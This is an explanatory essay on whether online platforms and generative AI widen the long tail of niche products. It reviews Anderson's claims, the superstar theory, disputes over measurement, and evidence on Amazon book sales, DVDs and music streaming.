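# Do digital platforms and generative AI widen the long tail of products and niche work?

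## The long-tail claim and how to measure it

The long tail is the many products in a market that each sell only a little, such as obscure memoirs, old ska albums and foreign films with small releases. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, gave the phrase its business meaning in *The Long Tail*, a 2004 article for the magazine that he expanded into a book in 2006. He predicted that online shops would move demand away from a few hits and toward an enormous number of niche products. Economists have argued about the prediction ever since, disagreeing about what people buy and, to a large extent, about how to measure it.

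Generative AI has reopened the question. These systems produce text, images, music or software on request, so the obscure things that online shops made cheap to sell are now cheap to create as well.

### The shelf-space argument

Anderson argues that a shop stocks only what enough local people will buy, because it pays rent on its shelf space and draws its customers from nearby. By Anderson's figures, a cinema needed about 1,500 viewers over two weeks to justify a screen, and a record shop needed to sell two copies of a CD a year to justify half an inch of shelf. Wal-Mart needed to sell 100,000 copies of a CD to justify stocking it, and fewer than 1% of CDs sold that many. A film could therefore have a large national audience but too few viewers in any one town to justify a screen. About 1.7 million Indians lived in the United States, yet *Lagaan*, the top-rated Hindi-language film, opened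 on two American screens.

An online seller pools demand from the whole country and pays far less than a shop does to keep a title available. How many less popular titles it can profitably carry depends on whether they are physical or digital. A revised edition of Anderson's *The Long Tail*, published in December 2004, distinguished two kinds of online seller. Amazon and Netflix (which then posted DVDs to subscribers) still stored physical goods, but they paid no shop rent and could carry many titles that a store could not. Rhapsody, a music-streaming service, paid almost nothing to add another entry to its database, so it had no economic reason to leave anything out.

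The anecdote behind the theory comes from Ecast, a company that supplied internet-connected jukeboxes to bars. Edward Cone, in *Chris Anderson*, an interview for CIO Insight, quotes the book's version. Ecast offered 10,000 albums, and Anderson had to estimate how many of them had at least one track played in a quarter. The usual rule of thumb, that a fifth of products bring in most of the sales, suggested about 20%. Anderson guessed 50%. The answer was 98%. (The 2004 article has slightly different numbers: 99% of the top 10,000 titles, at least once a month.)

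The 98% figure is weak evidence for the long-tail claim because a single play in three months is enough for an album to count. A few hundred albums could still take nearly all the money. *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (Tan and Netessine, 2013) also cites a 2006 report by the journalist Lee Gomes that the share of Ecast's albums with no plays in a quarter had risen from 2% to 12% as the catalogue grew. *The Backlash, Chapter 1* (Anderson, 2006) responded with data from Netflix, a bigger company, where customers rented 95% of the 60,000 DVDs at least once a quarter.

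The book attributes the long tail to three forces. The first is cheaper production. Tom Slee's *The Long Tail 4*, a commentary on the relevant chapter, gives the personal computer as Anderson's best example, since it gave ordinary people the tools to make things. The second is cheaper distribution, which is the shelf-space argument again. The third is a lower search cost, meaning the time and effort a buyer spends finding a suitable item. For example, Joe Simpson's *Touching the Void*, a climbing memoir from 1988, had almost gone out of print when Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* became a bestseller a decade later. Amazon's software recommended Simpson's book to buyers of Krakauer's, and by 2004 Simpson's was outselling Krakauer's by more than two to one.

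Cheap production and distribution do little without the third force. Anderson points to MP3.com, a site launched in 1997 where any band could upload its music. It had almost no well-known artists, so listeners had no familiar music to start from, and struggling bands mostly failed to find an audience.

### Three claims under one name

"The long tail" covers at least three claims, and they are easy to run together:

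1. More distinct items are on offer. This is a *longer* tail.
2. Niche items take a growing share of total demand. This is a *thicker* tail.
3. Niche items, added together, will outsell the hits.

Nobody seriously disputes the first claim, that the tail is longer online. According to Anderson's revised article, Rhapsody offered 735,000 songs when a typical Wal-Mart stocked 39,000, and Amazon listed 2.3 million books against 130,000 in a typical Barnes & Noble. The second claim, that the tail is also thicker, doesn't follow from the first, because a shop can add a million titles that nobody buys.

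The second claim is about change over time, which much of the early evidence didn't measure. A fifth of Netflix rentals fell outside the top 3,000 titles, roughly the number a Blockbuster video shop carried, but this shows only the size of the tail in one year, not whether it was growing. Sorting can also skew comparisons between online and physical shops. Knowledge at Wharton reports a talk in which Anderson said that the top 50 CDs made up 80% of offline sales and only 20% of online sales. Some of that gap may arise because people who want an obscure record go online when the local shop doesn't have it, while people who want the current hit buy it at Wal-Mart.

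The third claim is the famous one, and Anderson soon weakened it. In the original article, Anderson put more than half of Amazon's book sales outside the top 130,000 titles and concluded that the non-hits were a market "bigger than the hits". Two months later, Anderson revised the article, cutting the share to a quarter and changing the phrase to "potentially as big as the hits". Anderson (2007) explained in *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail* that the first estimate, which drew on work by economists at MIT, seemed to have undercounted the top sellers. By 2006, Anderson put the tail at 21% to 40% of sales at Rhapsody, Netflix and Amazon and said that the book named no market where the tail had overtaken the head, though Rhapsody's trend pointed to parity within five years. So even on Anderson's numbers, the third claim was a forecast. The second claim can be true without it,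 since a tail may grow from 10% of sales to 30% and stop there.

### The superstar effect

Economists already had a theory, called the superstar effect, that suggested the opposite. In 1981 Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn vastly more than rivals who sound almost the same to most listeners. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* sets out his two reasons. The first is imperfect substitution, where listeners will not accept several mediocre singers in place of one great one. The second is joint consumption, where a recording takes the singer the same effort whether a thousand people buy it or ten million. Together, these turn a small edge in talent into a huge edge in income, because the slightly better singer can serve almost the whole market at about the same price as the slightly worse one.

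Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the idea well beyond entertainment in their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society*. Frank's *It's a winner-take-all market* illustrates it with opera. At the start of the twentieth century, Iowa alone had well over a thousand opera houses, and thousands of sopranos made a modest living singing in such places. Then recordings let everyone hear the world's best soprano, and pressing her disc cost no more than pressing her understudy's. *The Winner-Take-All Society* describes the same pattern in journalism, where syndicated columnists displaced local journalists, and in tax preparation, where a handful of software developers replaced thousands of accountants. It adds that lower trade barriers and the spread of English have widened the market a top performer can reach. Tan and Netessine also take a social reason from the book, which is that people want to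 have seen the same films as their friends so that they can talk about them.

Both theories start from the fact that copying and delivery have become cheap. Anderson argues that this removes a disadvantage for obscure work, while Rosen argues that it removes a limit on sales of popular work. In *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010) attribute both effects to the same information technology and criticize the lack of consistent metrics for comparing them. The very top and the far tail can even gain share from the middle at the same time.

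Which of them dominates probably depends on how much buyers agree. Rosen's argument works best where most people would rank the sellers in the same order. A fan of ambient dub doesn't see the world's best soprano as a better version of what they want, so cheap delivery gives that fan more dub. In most markets, sellers differ both in ways that buyers agree on and in ways that are matters of taste, so theory alone won't settle the question.

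### One catalogue, two answers

Measuring the long tail starts with ranking the items from best-selling to worst-selling and plotting the sales of each. The few items at the left are the head, and the many that follow are the tail. The curve is often close to a power law, in which sales fall by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in rank number. Under a power law, the item at rank *r* sells *C*/*r*^*b*, where *C* is the sales of the top item and *b* sets how steeply sales drop. If *b* is 1, the tenth item sells a tenth as much as the first, and the thousandth sells a thousandth as much.

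Such a curve has no clear point where the head ends. An absolute measure defines the head as a set number of items, such as the top 100, however large the catalogue grows. A relative measure defines it as a percentage of the catalogue, such as the top 10%. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the long tail is widening.

Take an invented shop that expands from 1,000 titles to 10,000:

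| Share of sales | 1,000 titles | 10,000 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 titles (absolute head) | 60% | 50% |
| All other titles | 40% | 50% |
| Top 10% of titles (relative head) | 60% (100 titles) | 80% (1,000 titles) |
| Other 90% of titles | 40% (900 titles) | 20% (9,000 titles) |

The absolute and relative measures give opposite results for the same sales, and both are correct. The tail's share of sales rose from 40% to 50% by the absolute measure and fell from 40% to 20% by the relative measure.

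This is close to what a power law produces when a catalogue simply gets longer. With *b* equal to 1, the share of the top 100 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 divided by the same sum extended to the last title. For 1,000 titles that is 5.19/7.49, or 69%. For 10,000 titles it is 5.19/9.79, or 53%. The share of the top 10% rises from 69% to 76% (7.49/9.79). The shape of the curve stays the same. If the new titles bring in new purchases, the old hits need not have lost any sales.

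Anderson defended the absolute measure. He defined the head as the stock of a typical store of the largest physical retailer in the market, and the tail as everything else. Netflix had grown from 4,000 titles in 2000 to more than 70,000, and over the same years the top 100 films had fallen from 27% of rentals to 17%. Those 100 films had also gone from 2.5% of the catalogue to about 0.1%, so an analyst working in percentages would see a market more dependent on hits. Anderson called this "the Percentage Mistake". Marginal Revolution's *Has "The Long Tail" been refuted?* (2008) similarly objected to measuring by deciles, partly because a decile table of one existing market leaves out new services and whole new genres, which are part of the effect.

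Tan and Netessine argue instead for defining hits as a percentage of the films available, not as a fixed number of films. If viewers with five films to choose from mostly watch one, and viewers with 500 mostly watch 100, the hits are the top fifth in both cases, and it would be odd to count only the single top film as a hit in both. They tested the two measures on about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 Netflix users gave to 17,770 films between 2000 and 2005, using ratings as a proxy for demand. In absolute terms the hits lost share, as Anderson said. The lowest-ranked films also lost share, but this means little because the bottom 100 titles become more obscure every year as the catalogue grows. In relative terms the hits gained share, with the top 20% of films going from 86% of ratings to 90%. Tan and Netessine conclude that new films were appearing faster than viewers could discover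 them.

Each measure is biased. If the invented shop added 9,000 titles that nobody ever buys, the top 10% would go from 60% of sales to 100%, even though every existing title sold as much as before. Tan and Netessine guard against this by leaving out films with no current ratings, but a film with one rating still counts in full. The absolute measure is biased toward showing a thicker tail. It shows one whenever the new titles sell something and the old hits do not grow to match, even if each new title sells only one copy.

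The absolute measure shows how much demand a physical shop would miss. The relative measure is more useful to a writer who wants to know whether a typical title in the catalogue finds readers. When Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School reported in 2008 that sales were concentrating on hits, Anderson replied that different definitions of head and tail "will generate wildly different results" (quoted in SmoothSpan Blog, 2008), a fair point that also applies to his own results.

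### Who gains, and from what

Shares of sales, however measured, are a stand-in for things people care about more, such as how much buyers gain. Economists measure that gain as consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. A reader who finds the one good book on a rare disease may value it at many times its price, but the sale counts as only one copy in sales data. Economists used consumer surplus to estimate the benefit of Amazon's larger selection.

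Producers' earnings can move in the opposite direction. Suppose the invented shop sells a million copies a year both before and after it expands. Sales outside the top 100 rise from 400,000 to 500,000, but 9,900 titles now share those sales instead of 900, so the average falls from 444 copies to 51. This is dilution, in which the number of works grows faster than demand and each earns less. Existing producers may also lose sales to the newcomers, which is displacement. If the older titles hold ranks 101 to 1,000, their combined share of sales drops from 40% to 30%. Anderson acknowledged that the big money is in aggregation, at companies like eBay and iTunes, and that for a producer far down the tail "even doubling a small number still leaves a pretty small number".

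A count of titles does not measure how different the items are from one another, so it cannot confirm Anderson's expectation that online selection would bring much more cultural diversity. The 9,000 new titles could cover 9,000 neglected subjects or all be nearly identical colouring books, and the sales table would look the same. Distinguishing between these cases requires comparing the items themselves.

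These distinctions matter more with generative AI than they did with online shops. A platform such as Amazon lowers the cost of stocking, delivering and finding existing products. Anderson's first force did include cheaper tools, but a person with a personal computer still had to write the novel. A generative system can draft it, so a catalogue can grow much faster than the hours people put into it, and a producer's earnings per title may collapse while earnings per hour hold steady. The system can also replace the specialist. A bakery that once searched an online marketplace for a logo designer can generate a logo instead. The bakery still gets its niche item, but the designer loses the job and no sale appears in any ranking. The long tail could therefore grow when measured by what people use, even as it shrinks when measured by what they pay specialists for.

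## Books on Amazon, 2000 to 2008

Amazon shows the sales rank of its books but not the number of copies sold, so measuring the tail requires estimating sales from rank. In *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003), Brynjolfsson, Smith and Hu did this using one publisher's records. They then estimated the value of obscure books to readers, and calculated that the tail made up 39.2% of Amazon's sales. A blogger complained in *What's with the Long Tail?* (2005) that Anderson had updated this figure to "more than half" using an unpublished calculation and reported the result as fact.

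### Turning ranks into copies

The publisher knew how many copies of its own titles Amazon sold each week. The economists matched these numbers to Amazon's ranks for 321 books, the most popular at rank 238 and the least popular at rank 961,367. That gave them 901 weekly observations. They dropped the 40 in which a book sold nothing, because zero has no logarithm, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the other 861:

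log(quantity) = 10.526 − 0.871 × log(rank)

This is a power law with *b* equal to 0.871. It predicts about 91 copies a week at rank 1,000, between one and two at rank 100,000, and one copy every four or five weeks at rank 1,000,000.

The economists also estimated the slope by experiment. A researcher who buys several copies of a slow-selling book can calculate the slope directly from the resulting change in rank. Their estimate was 0.916. Goolsbee and Chevalier (2002), in *Measuring Prices and Price Competition Online*, used ranks in the same way to study competition between Amazon and Barnes & Noble, and estimated a slope of 0.855 from their own purchases. The similar results looked reassuring, and the technique spread. Liebowitz and Zentner (2023), in *The Challenges of Using Ranks to Estimate Sales*, estimate that more than 400 papers had used it by 2021.

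To get from single books to the whole tail, the economists added up predicted sales over all ranks by taking the area under the curve. If *N* is the number of titles, the share of sales beyond rank *r* is

(*N*^0.129 − *r*^0.129) / (*N*^0.129 − 1)

where 0.129 is 1 − 0.871. The constant 10.526 cancels out, because it scales every book's sales equally. For Amazon's 2.3 million titles, *N*^0.129 is 6.617. For rank 100,000 the corresponding number is 4.416. The share is therefore (6.617 − 4.416)/(6.617 − 1), or 39.2%.

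Rank 100,000 is an absolute cut-off and matches the number of titles stocked by a typical Barnes & Noble superstore. A large independent bookshop carried about 40,000 titles, and 47.9% of Amazon's sales fell beyond rank 40,000. The formula puts 29.3% of sales beyond rank 250,000.

The data came from one publisher, but Amazon ranks all publishers' books together, so a given rank should mean roughly the same number of copies whoever published the book. A more serious problem is that the sample stopped at rank 961,367, and the formula places about an eighth of all Amazon's sales beyond that point. Nearly a third of the 39.2% therefore comes from books more obscure than any in the sample.

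The formula also assumes that all 2.3 million titles in print sell at the predicted rate, but many sell nothing. Liebowitz and Zentner cite a sample of 2,862 editions of very old former bestsellers, all listed as available in 2012. Over thirteen years, 83% of them did not sell a copy. They calculate that with 1 million titles instead of 2.3 million, the share of sales beyond rank 250,000 falls from 29% to 20%. By the same formula, the share beyond rank 100,000 falls from 39% to 31%.

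The slope affects the estimate even more. An earlier analysis of Amazon ranks, which helped to inspire the method, had found a slope of 1.11 in its larger sample. Using that slope in the formula cuts the share beyond rank 250,000 to about 7%. In *Predicting the long tail of book sales*, Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2010) modelled how books accumulate sales instead of using the regression. They also found the answer very sensitive to the exponent, and thought the tail was probably closer to 20% of Amazon's sales than to 40%. Amazon's chief executive had also given a figure of 20%.

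### What the obscure books were worth

Americans spent about $24.6 billion on books in 2000, 6% of it online. If niche books made up the same share of sales at all online booksellers as at Amazon, online niche sales came to roughly $578 million.

The next step was to turn sales into consumer surplus. A book that no shop stocks is like a book priced so high that nobody buys it. When the book becomes available at an ordinary price, readers gain the whole area under the demand curve above that price. The size of the area depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in copies sold when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is the same at every price, so that the quantity sold at price *p* is *A* × *p*^*e*, where *A* is a constant and *e* is the elasticity. Adding up the area from the actual price to infinity gives a simple formula for a newly available product:

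surplus = −sales / (1 + elasticity)

With an elasticity of −1.79, the surplus is $578 million divided by 0.79, or $731 million. With −1.56, it is $578 million divided by 0.56, or $1.03 billion. These are the two ends of the published range. The formula works only for elasticities below −1, and small changes in elasticity near that limit change the result a lot. An elasticity of −1.2 would give $2.9 billion, and −3 would give $289 million.

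The economists inferred how niche readers react to prices from publishers' profit margins, rather than observing it directly. They used a textbook rule: a seller that maximises profit sets its price so that the margin, as a fraction of the price, equals 1 divided by the size of the price elasticity of demand. The less buyers react to price, the larger the margin. An elasticity of −1.56 corresponds to a margin of 64%, and −1.79 to a margin of 56%. The inference holds only if publishers price this way and if readers of obscure books react to prices much as other readers do.

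A constant elasticity also implies that some readers would pay almost anything. At an elasticity of −1.56, readers would keep 28% of the surplus even if every niche book cost ten times as much. It is hard to believe that so much of the value depends on the few specialists who might pay $300 for a $30 monograph.

In the published version of the paper, the estimated gain from variety was seven to ten times the gain from competition and lower prices, which implies that the latter was worth roughly $100 million. The working paper's estimate was at least five times. A large gap is plausible because an online buyer saves a dollar or two on a bestseller but gains everything an otherwise unavailable book is worth to them above its price.

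Even without Amazon, a reader in 2000 could have asked a local shop to order one of these books, and some would have done so. For those readers Amazon saved a wait and some bother, which is worth much less than the book. Shops also vary their stock to suit local tastes instead of all carrying the national top 100,000 titles. A shop near a naval base may carry plenty of naval history that ranks far down Amazon's list, and its customers gain little from finding the same books online. Quan and Williams (2018), in *Product variety, across‐market demand heterogeneity, and the value of online retail*, measured the effect of local stocking using an online retailer's detailed data on shoes. Tastes differed a great deal from place to place, and once they allowed for local shops catering to those tastes, the gains from online variety were 45% lower than in earlier studies. Nobody has shown that the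 same reduction applies to books, but the result suggests that the 2003 figure is too high.

### The 2008 re-estimate

In *From Niches to Riches*, a 2006 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith predicted that growth in the long tail would lead to further growth. Readers who found one obscure book would develop a taste for more, and producers who could now reach niche buyers would make more for them. Print-on-demand, for example, allowed a small publisher to print a single copy for about $3, while traditional printing was profitable only for runs of 1,000 or more.

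There was also a good argument that sales could have drifted back toward the hits, since Amazon's first customers may have had unusual tastes and mainstream shoppers later joined them. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith tested both possibilities in *A Longer Tail?* with new data. A major publisher gave them Amazon sales and ranks for 1,598 titles over ten weeks in the summer of 2008, or 15,980 observations. The ranks ran from 71 to 5,350,140, so this sample reached much further into the tail than the first.

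Fitting the same kind of straight line to 901 of the new observations, chosen to match the ranks in the old sample, gave a flatter slope of −0.613, compared with −0.871 before. The two lines cross at rank 14,949. Books more popular than that sold fewer copies than books at the same rank had sold in 2000, and less popular books sold more. At rank 100,000, predicted sales rose from about 1.6 copies a week to 2.7.

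This is the best evidence that Amazon's tail grew thicker, but it has weaknesses. Rank explains 31% of the variation in logged sales in the 2008 sample, compared with 80% in the earlier one. Liebowitz and Zentner also note that Amazon reported ranks inconsistently before 2004, so the older ranks may not be fully comparable with those from 2008.

The old method gave an implausible result on the larger 2008 sample. A straight line fitted to all the 2008 data has a slope of only −0.555, which implies that books beyond rank 100,000 made up 82.57% of Amazon's sales. The error has two main causes. First, more than half of the 15,980 observations were weeks in which a book sold nothing, and the method dropped them. At the most obscure ranks, it therefore kept only the books that happened to sell a copy that week and treated them as typical. Second, it fitted a single slope across all ranks.

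The new method kept the zeros by using a regression designed for counts, and let the slope change at three points along the ranking. The fitted slope is about −0.78 down to roughly rank 130,000, steepens to about −1.2 over the next few hundred thousand books, and reaches about −1.7 beyond rank 450,000. Sales in the far tail therefore fall faster than they would under a power law. The estimated niche share is 36.7%. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Statistical meaning of The Long Tail* (2010) quotes a concession from a 2010 version that something may "limit Amazon's ability to sell books that are extremely niche."

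According to the abstract of the 2010 version, reproduced in Club Troppo's *May Amazon's tail continue to fatten* (2010), niche books had come to account for a larger share of sales. The headline estimates of that share fell from 39.2% for 2000 to 36.7% for 2008, but they are not comparable because the first comes from a straight line and the second from a bent one. A bent line would probably have given a lower share for 2000, in which case 36.7% could be a rise. However, the older sample contained no books beyond rank 1,000,000, so nobody could fit the far end of that curve. The claim of growth therefore depends on the matched sample, analysed with the straight-line method that the same study had found inadequate. The matched comparison is still informative because the two samples cover similar ranks and lost almost the same number of zeros (41 and 40). It supports a thicker tail among moderately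 obscure books but does not cover the millions of titles ranked below them.

The surplus estimate rose much more clearly, to between $3.93 billion and $5.04 billion in 2008. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as five times the 2003 figures, which they now thought were probably too high. Almost none of the increase comes from the niche share. Readers gained more from Amazon's obscure books mainly because many more of them were shopping online. American spending on books had grown to $37.3 billion, and the online portion had gone from 6% to between 21% and 30%, so online spending was five to eight times larger than in 2000.

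### Checking the curve against actual sales

Earlier work had suggested that the line was bent. *The Dynamics of Book Sales*, a 2004 analysis, found a slope of about −0.5 among better-selling books and a bend at the obscure end. Liebowitz and Zentner no longer had to guess at the curve, because they bought data from BookScan, which collects checkout records from about 16,000 American outlets, including Amazon, and covers about 85% of the printed-book market.

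In their main data, on adult fiction and children's books, the relationship is curved in every year from 2004 to 2016. Ignoring the minus sign, the slope rises from 0.54 among the bestsellers to 3.91 among the slowest sellers. In 2009, 5% of the 424,653 editions accounted for 84% of sales, and the median edition sold eight copies.

A straight line fits such data badly. When Liebowitz and Zentner fitted one to all the 2009 editions, it predicted sales of 366 trillion books, but actual sales were 424 million. The 2003 study avoided such large errors because its sample leaned toward fairly successful books, which lie on a flatter part of the curve. As a result, however, its line overstated the sales of obscure books, which the study was meant to measure.

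Liebowitz and Zentner conclude that the large welfare gain in the 2003 study is an artifact of its power-law assumption. They also cite a separate estimate they made with a colleague, that online access most likely raised sales of obscure editions by 2% to 6%. By their calculation, the 2003 prediction was about ten times too high.

Their case is strong against the 2003 number but weaker against the 2008 number, which already allows for a curve and uses Amazon's own sales. BookScan adds Amazon's sales to those of thousands of ordinary shops, and a reader who can't find an obscure book in a shop is especially likely to go to Amazon. Amazon's curve should therefore have a thicker tail than the whole market's. Niche books can make up a third of Amazon's sales while total sales of niche books barely rise, if most of those purchases would have happened elsewhere. In that case, the 36.7% is about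 right for Amazon, but using it to calculate billions of dollars of surplus exaggerates what readers gained.

### Later estimates from other platforms

In *Gains from Product Variety*, Brynjolfsson, Chen and Gao (2022) used transaction records from China's largest e-commerce platform, so they didn't have to infer copies sold from sales ranks or elasticities from margins. The records covered three categories of books: foreign languages, reference, and philosophy and religion. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of distinct titles and editions on sale rose by 98%, from 167,116 to 330,597.

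The top 1,000 books' share of sales rose from 56% to 58%. By this absolute measure, the tail contained many more books but had a slightly smaller share of sales. Sales also became more concentrated by the relative measure, because the top 1,000 made up only 0.3% of the catalogue, down from 0.6%.

To estimate price elasticities, the economists compared sales of the same item in the same week across counties with different shipping fees. Sellers typically apply one fee schedule to many items, so a single book's popularity in one county is unlikely to affect the fee. In 2015, a 1% higher price cut sales of the top 1,000 books by 1.9% and sales of all other books by 1.5%. Buyers of niche books were less sensitive to price, presumably because they had fewer alternatives.

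The economists then used a model in which new products are worth more to buyers when they attract a larger share of spending and when existing products are poorer substitutes for them. They estimated the gain from four years of added variety at 1.45 billion yuan, about 120% of 2019 spending on these books. This was about forty times the gain from lower prices, compared with seven to ten times in the first Amazon study. The economists report that Quan and Williams found the two gains about equal.

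Even with better data, the estimated gain depends heavily on the elasticity. In a simpler version of the model with one elasticity for all books, the gain is 55% of spending at an elasticity of −2.2, 94% at −1.8 and 276% at −1.4. The economists used their 2015 elasticities to be cautious, since the 2019 ones were closer to −1 and would have made the gain larger. The model also treats each seller's listing as a separate product, so some of the measured variety is the same book from a different seller. And it assumes that anything people buy in the new part of the catalogue was worth buying, which is a less safe assumption for AI-written books.

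The geographical result fits Anderson's shelf-space argument well. Buyers in sparsely populated counties gained more than those in cities, and buyers far from Hangzhou, the centre of Chinese e-commerce, gained more than those closer to it. Local shops in these places probably offer the least choice.

None of these estimates accounts for the difficulty of searching through more products. Daniel Ershov measured this effect on Google Play, the app store for Android phones, in work summarized in the American Economic Association's *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024). In early 2014 Google split its 6 categories of games into 18 but left those for other apps unchanged, which let Ershov use the other apps as a comparison group. Downloads of games rose relative to other apps, most of all in the categories with the fewest games, where each one was easier to spot. Developers responded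 by adding games, and the number on offer grew by about 34%. The new categories and extra variety would have been worth nearly $70 million a year to American users, but each added game made the others harder to find, which cut the gain almost in half.

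## Music and film sales, and the case for hits

Much of the evidence against the long tail came from music and film, where Anderson had found many of his best examples. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, Elberse (2008) argued that hits still dominated online and that media companies should keep investing in them. She drew on records from a music-streaming service, a DVD-rental service and Nielsen, which tracks sales across many shops.

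### Plays, rentals and downloads

Rhapsody charged a fixed monthly fee, so subscribers paid nothing extra to try an obscure song. Over three months in 2006, more than 60,000 subscribers played tracks 32 million times from a catalogue of just over 1 million. The top 10% of tracks accounted for 78% of the plays, and the top 1% for 32%. That is an average of nearly 1,000 plays per track in the top 1%, and between seven and eight per track in the bottom 90%.

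Demand was less concentrated at Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its customers. Over six months in 2006, the top 10% of its 15,768 titles accounted for 48% of rentals, and the top 1% for 18%. The top 1% was about 150 films, roughly as many as the big Hollywood studios released to cinemas in a year.

Each dataset covers only a few months, so neither shows whether demand was shifting. For music, Elberse also followed the sales of 3,300 artists from January 2005 to April 2007, while digital sales grew from a third of all units to nearly two-thirds. Some demand moved into the tail, but sales of digital tracks were more concentrated on hits than sales of physical albums, and concentration rose as digital sales grew. Artists on independent labels gained a little share among obscure titles but lost share to the major labels' stars among popular ones.

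Comparing tracks with albums exaggerates the change in taste, though. People who bought a CD for one hit also got the other songs on it, while people who downloaded music could buy just the hit. Copyhype, a copyright blog, quotes an analysis by Glenn Peoples of *Billboard* that treats the two formats separately. Between 2004 and 2009, American album sales became significantly less concentrated on hits, especially for digital albums, while sales of digital tracks became more concentrated.

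### American video sales, 2000 to 2005

The most detailed evidence on change over time comes from video. *Superstars and Underdogs* (Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee, 2007) tracked weekly American sales of a random sample of nearly 5,500 titles from January 2000 to August 2005. A typical video shop carried about 5,000 titles, while Amazon's DVD range had grown from about 2,000 in 1998 to more than 80,000.

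The two economists sorted titles into bands by weekly sales and estimated how the number in each band had changed. Their estimates adjust for changes in the mix of genres, age ratings and formats, and another version also adjusts for the number of titles on offer.

| Copies sold in a week | Titles in 2005, relative to 2000 | Also allowing for titles on offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 times as many | 2.0 times |
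| 1 to 10 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 11 to 28 | 1.2 times | 0.9 times |
| 29 to 125 | 1.8 times | 0.8 times |
| More than 125 | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |

The number of titles selling a few copies a week nearly doubled, as Anderson would expect. But the number that sold no copies more than quadrupled, and Elberse concluded that the tail was getting longer and flatter, with little money in it. Once the estimates account for the number of titles on offer, the 2005 increases among slow-selling and unsold titles are no longer statistically significant, but the fall among the best sellers still is.

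Elberse's article describes that fall as a drop of more than 50% in the number of titles "in the top 10% of weekly sales". The phrase refers to a fixed threshold of 125 copies a week, which marks the top tenth of sales over the whole period, so the number of titles above it can change. The number of strong sellers halved relative to what the model predicted from the mix of titles, at a time when DVDs went from 24% of units sold to 97%. In the raw sample, the number of titles selling more than 87 copies in a typical week rose from 257 in 2000 to 401 in 2004.

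That change of format also makes the superstar result harder to interpret. Among VHS tapes, the top 1% of weekly sales figures rose from 50% to 67% of copies sold, but hardly anybody was buying tapes by 2005. Among DVDs, the share of the top 1% fell from 54% to 51%, while that of the top 10% rose from 84% to 91%. The gains went to a fairly broad group of popular DVDs rather than the few biggest.

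Dilution reduced sales of mid-ranking DVDs more than sales of top sellers. The economists estimate that a mid-ranking DVD in 2005 sold roughly two-thirds fewer copies a week than a comparable one in 2000, while a DVD at the edge of the top 1% sold about 40% fewer.

Nielsen's figures left out Wal-Mart, which carried about 1,500 popular DVDs, and outside sellers on Amazon, who probably sold many obscure ones. These omissions bias the results in opposite directions. Nielsen also couldn't release online sales separately, so the study shows how the whole market changed as online shopping grew, but can't prove that online shopping caused the change.

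### Who rents obscure films, and whether they like them

Elberse explained these patterns with a theory from 1963. In *Formal Theories of Mass Behavior*, the sociologist William McPhee described two regularities in the audiences for products such as books and films. The first, which he called "natural monopoly", is that light consumers make up an unusually large part of a hit's audience. A person who watches two films a year will probably watch two well-known ones. The second, "double jeopardy", is that few people know an obscure product, and those who do tend to like it less than they like popular ones. McPhee reasoned that people who come across obscure titles usually know many alternatives, so they can tell when a more popular one is better.

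McPhee had mostly studied choices among fewer than a dozen alternatives, but the natural-monopoly pattern also appeared at Quickflix, which offered almost 16,000. Customers who rented at least one film from the most popular tenth of the catalogue rented 20 films on average over six months. Those who rented at least one from the least popular tenth rented 50 on average. Even this second group took 34% of their films from the top tenth and only 8% from the bottom. Elberse concluded that no group had a special taste for obscure films, and that the customers who rented them simply rented a lot of films.

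Part of the gap between 20 and 50 arises because 50 films picked at random are more likely to include a very obscure one than 20 are. Tan and Netessine avoided this problem in their Netflix study by comparing the same user's choices across months. When a user rated five more films in a month, the popularity rank of their typical choice moved only about 0.45% further down the list. The link between heavy viewing and obscure choices therefore looks weak.

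Double jeopardy also appeared at Quickflix, where more popular films had higher average ratings. The differences were modest, with each tenth of the catalogue averaging between 2.9 and 3.5. Heavy renters gave obscure films unusually low ratings and hits unusually high ones, so they weren't simply harsher critics.

This is evidence against the romantic version of the long tail, in which each obscure film delights the few people who find it, but it is weaker evidence against the economic version. The bottom tenth of Quickflix's list was its 1,577 least-rented DVDs, whereas Anderson's tail began after the 3,000 titles that a Blockbuster shop stocked, so it included films of middling popularity. Average ratings also hide differences between viewers. If one viewer loves an obscure documentary and three are bored by it, its average rating is poor, but the first viewer has still gained something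 that no shop would have offered.

### Anderson's and Cowen's replies

Anderson accepted Elberse's data but disputed the definition of a hit, in a reply quoted at length in SmoothSpan Blog's *Anderson/Elberse Long Tail Debate Reveals a Lot of Internet Subtleties* (2008). Elberse had remarked that 1% of a million tracks is 10,000, which "when translated into album terms" equalled a typical Wal-Mart's entire music stock. Anderson left out the words about albums and treated the 10,000 tracks as the head. That gave the head 32% of Rhapsody's plays and the tail 68%. At Quickflix, the 3,000 DVDs that matched a Blockbuster's stock took 70% of rentals. Rhapsody is therefore more hit-driven than Quickflix if hits are defined as a top percentage of titles, but less so if they are defined by the number of titles a shop stocks.

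The 68% figure is too high because a Wal-Mart stocked far more than 10,000 tracks. Anderson gave the number as 39,000 in a revised article published by ChangeThis in 2004. The book used 50,000, as Anderson acknowledged in the reply. Elberse's numbers limit how large the tail could be under either figure. The tracks between the top 1% and the top 10% took 46% of plays, and the more popular among them must have taken at least their proportional share. So the top 39,000 tracks took at least 46% of plays, and the top 50,000 took at least 51%. A smooth curve through the two published points suggests about 60% for the head and 40% for the tail. That is still a lot of listening to songs Wal-Mart didn't carry, but it doesn't support Anderson's statement that the tail's share of Rhapsody plays had grown beyond what the book reported.

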